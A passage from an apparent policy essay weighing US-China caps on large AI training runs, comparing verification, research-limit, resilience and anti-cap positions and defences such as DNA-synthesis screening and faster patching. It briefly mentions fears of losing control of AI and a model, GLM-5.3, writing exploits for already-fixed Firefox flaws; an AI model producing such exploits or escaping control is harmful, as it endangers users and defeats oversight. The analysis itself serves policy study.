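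Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large runs without limiting their size. It would remove less of *L* than a cap, but it would also impose a smaller burden, so it could pass the test when a cap fails.

### Where the main positions disagree

People who have considered the same evidence reach four broad positions on training caps. The table shows roughly what each position assumes about the rule's terms.

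| Position | Risk from large runs (*L*) | Share removed (*c*) | Rise in small-scale risk (*d*) | Other costs (*K*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verify large runs and accept the rest | High | High if inspectors get full access | Small | Acceptable |
| Cap training and restrict research | Very high | High at first, but falls without limits on research | Smaller if research slows | High but justified |
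| Put resilience first | Real, but slower to affect society | Limited, because capable models stay available | Large if defences are neglected | Large if rules protect the status quo |
| Reject caps | Disputed | Close to zero | Varies | Too high, especially for the country behind |

A commentary in AI Frontiers makes the most confident case for verifying large runs. It proposes that the United States and China place inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies, with read-only access to messages, code, work logs and records of chip use. The companies already keep most of these records, and inspectors could use AI to search them. Chipmakers' records would help reveal hidden projects. The commentary claims that governments already have the technology for a slowdown but lack the will. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, agree that outsiders can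 verify and audit limits on frontier development.

AI Frontiers responds to the worry about secrecy by noting that AI companies' secrets already leak through staff who change jobs, published research and cyberattacks. This lowers *K* for commercial secrets, but a government might still refuse to let a rival's inspectors near military work on the same machines. The proposal also covers only frontier companies, so it would not detect someone fine-tuning an open model on a few chips. Its supporters can reply that this risk is mostly part of *R* and exists without the treaty.

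MIRI's researchers think such an arrangement would not last unless it also limited research. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, argues that controls on chips and research are both needed. He cites a study of the new methods used to build Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had created about half of these methods with less computing capacity than eight H100s, which is half the amount the MIRI draft exempts. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. A cap would therefore slow this research but not stop it.

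Scher lists 28 ways to verify research limits, including financial rewards for whistleblowers, AI that reviews companies' code, search warrants and sting operations. He estimates informally that outlawing the research would reduce effort on it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, and calls the figure speculative. Limiting research in this way slows the fall in *c* but makes *K* much larger, since many of the methods involve watching scientists closely. Whether the larger *K* is acceptable depends mostly on *L*. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10 per cent chance of extinction intolerable, and think a halt is the only acceptable protection against losing control of AI.

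A third group would put resilience first. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, the founders of a new research organisation, call AI transformative in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they think how fast people and institutions change will limit its effects more than its capabilities will. Two of them earlier compared AI to electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that work even when anyone can get one. They call resilience the most neglected part of AI safety.

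This position lowers *L* as well as *c*. If institutions slow the effects of AI, society has more chances to notice and correct a mistake, and a cap on training removes less danger. Kapoor and colleagues argue that AI cannot yet do open-ended AI research, citing tests in which expert reviewers rejected papers written by the leading AI agents. They plan to repeat the tests as models improve, and the results could change quickly. They also accept that slowing down can "buy valuable time", so their view allows for a cap, but they object to making it the main protection. This view will not satisfy someone who fears a superintelligence that could overpower every institution, because better institutions would not help much against it.

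The last group rejects caps because it thinks they cannot work or would do harm. Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du argue that they cannot work in the University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026). A laboratory that slows down alone may lose its lead, and Washington and Beijing each fear losing theirs to the other in the same way. Zhang and Du recommend narrower cooperation to contain AI-enabled cyber incidents before they spread through other countries and shared software. Neither government would have to trust the other, share its models or slow down.

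That proposal is easier to agree on than a cap and would reduce some risks both above and below the cap's threshold. The argument against slowing down is less convincing as an objection to a verified treaty, because it applies when neither side can tell whether the other has stopped, and inspections are meant to let them tell. If inspections cannot do this without exposing too many secrets, as Coe and Vaynman's theory suggests may happen, then *c* is indeed close to zero.

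The argument that caps do harm is mostly about who would be harmed. In September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed American companies' calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering". Leicht and Singer attribute this partly to fear that the United States wants to contain China's economy, and think Beijing's position may change if its own companies' models show signs of catastrophic risk. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue that China will not sign an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should use the threat of throttling to obtain a mutual agreement. Such a threat would make refusing worse for China but would not address its objection to second place. Giving China a larger share of permitted computing power would address that objection more directly, but would disadvantage the United States.

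### Defences for the part nobody verifies

Governments can build defences against small-scale risk with or without a treaty. These defences determine how much danger remains after a cap, but not whether the cap is worthwhile, because *R* cancels. They also matter to *d*, because a treaty would be worse than it looked if it led governments to neglect them.

DNA-synthesis screening is meant to keep people from making biological weapons. Companies that make DNA to order compare each order with the genetic sequences of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. These checks work the same way whichever AI model advised the customer, even if nobody knew about the model. Screening also acts at the laboratory stage, where most of the work remains even after good written advice. But a buyer may find a supplier that does not screen, and software that looks for known sequences may miss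 an altered one. The case for screening rests more on reasoning than on results, because biological attacks are too rare for anyone to measure how many it has prevented.

The evidence for faster software patching is more direct, because GLM-5.3's exploits for Firefox used flaws that the developers had already fixed. Users are exposed from the time an attacker has a working exploit until they install the update. If the attacker needs one day to write the exploit and the update takes fourteen days to reach the user, the user is exposed for thirteen days. Delivering the update in three days would cut this to two. Patching does nothing against flaws that only the attacker knows about, and hospitals and power companies often cannot restart their machines whenever a fix appears. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that American infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster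 than they can guard against its risks, so the number of systems to protect is also growing.

Domestic law can cover activity that treaty inspectors will never see. Governments can punish people who use AI to commit crimes, and can require companies to test models before offering them to the public. China already requires registration and testing, and according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), China introduced the world's most detailed AI rules without dramatically slowing innovation. This is evidence that such rules need not slow innovation much, but not that they prevent serious harm. A registration rule for companies also has little effect on someone who runs a downloaded model in private.

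Money for defences has begun to arrive. *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to what it calls societal resilience. The value of this money will depend on whether it reaches organisations that cannot pay for their own protection, such as small hospitals and the volunteers who maintain widely used software.

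Negotiators could also write some defences into the treaty, so that governments could not treat a training cap as a substitute for them. Several of these defences would be easier to check than a training run. For example, an inspectorate could test whether a country's DNA suppliers screen their orders by placing orders they ought to refuse and seeing which are filled.
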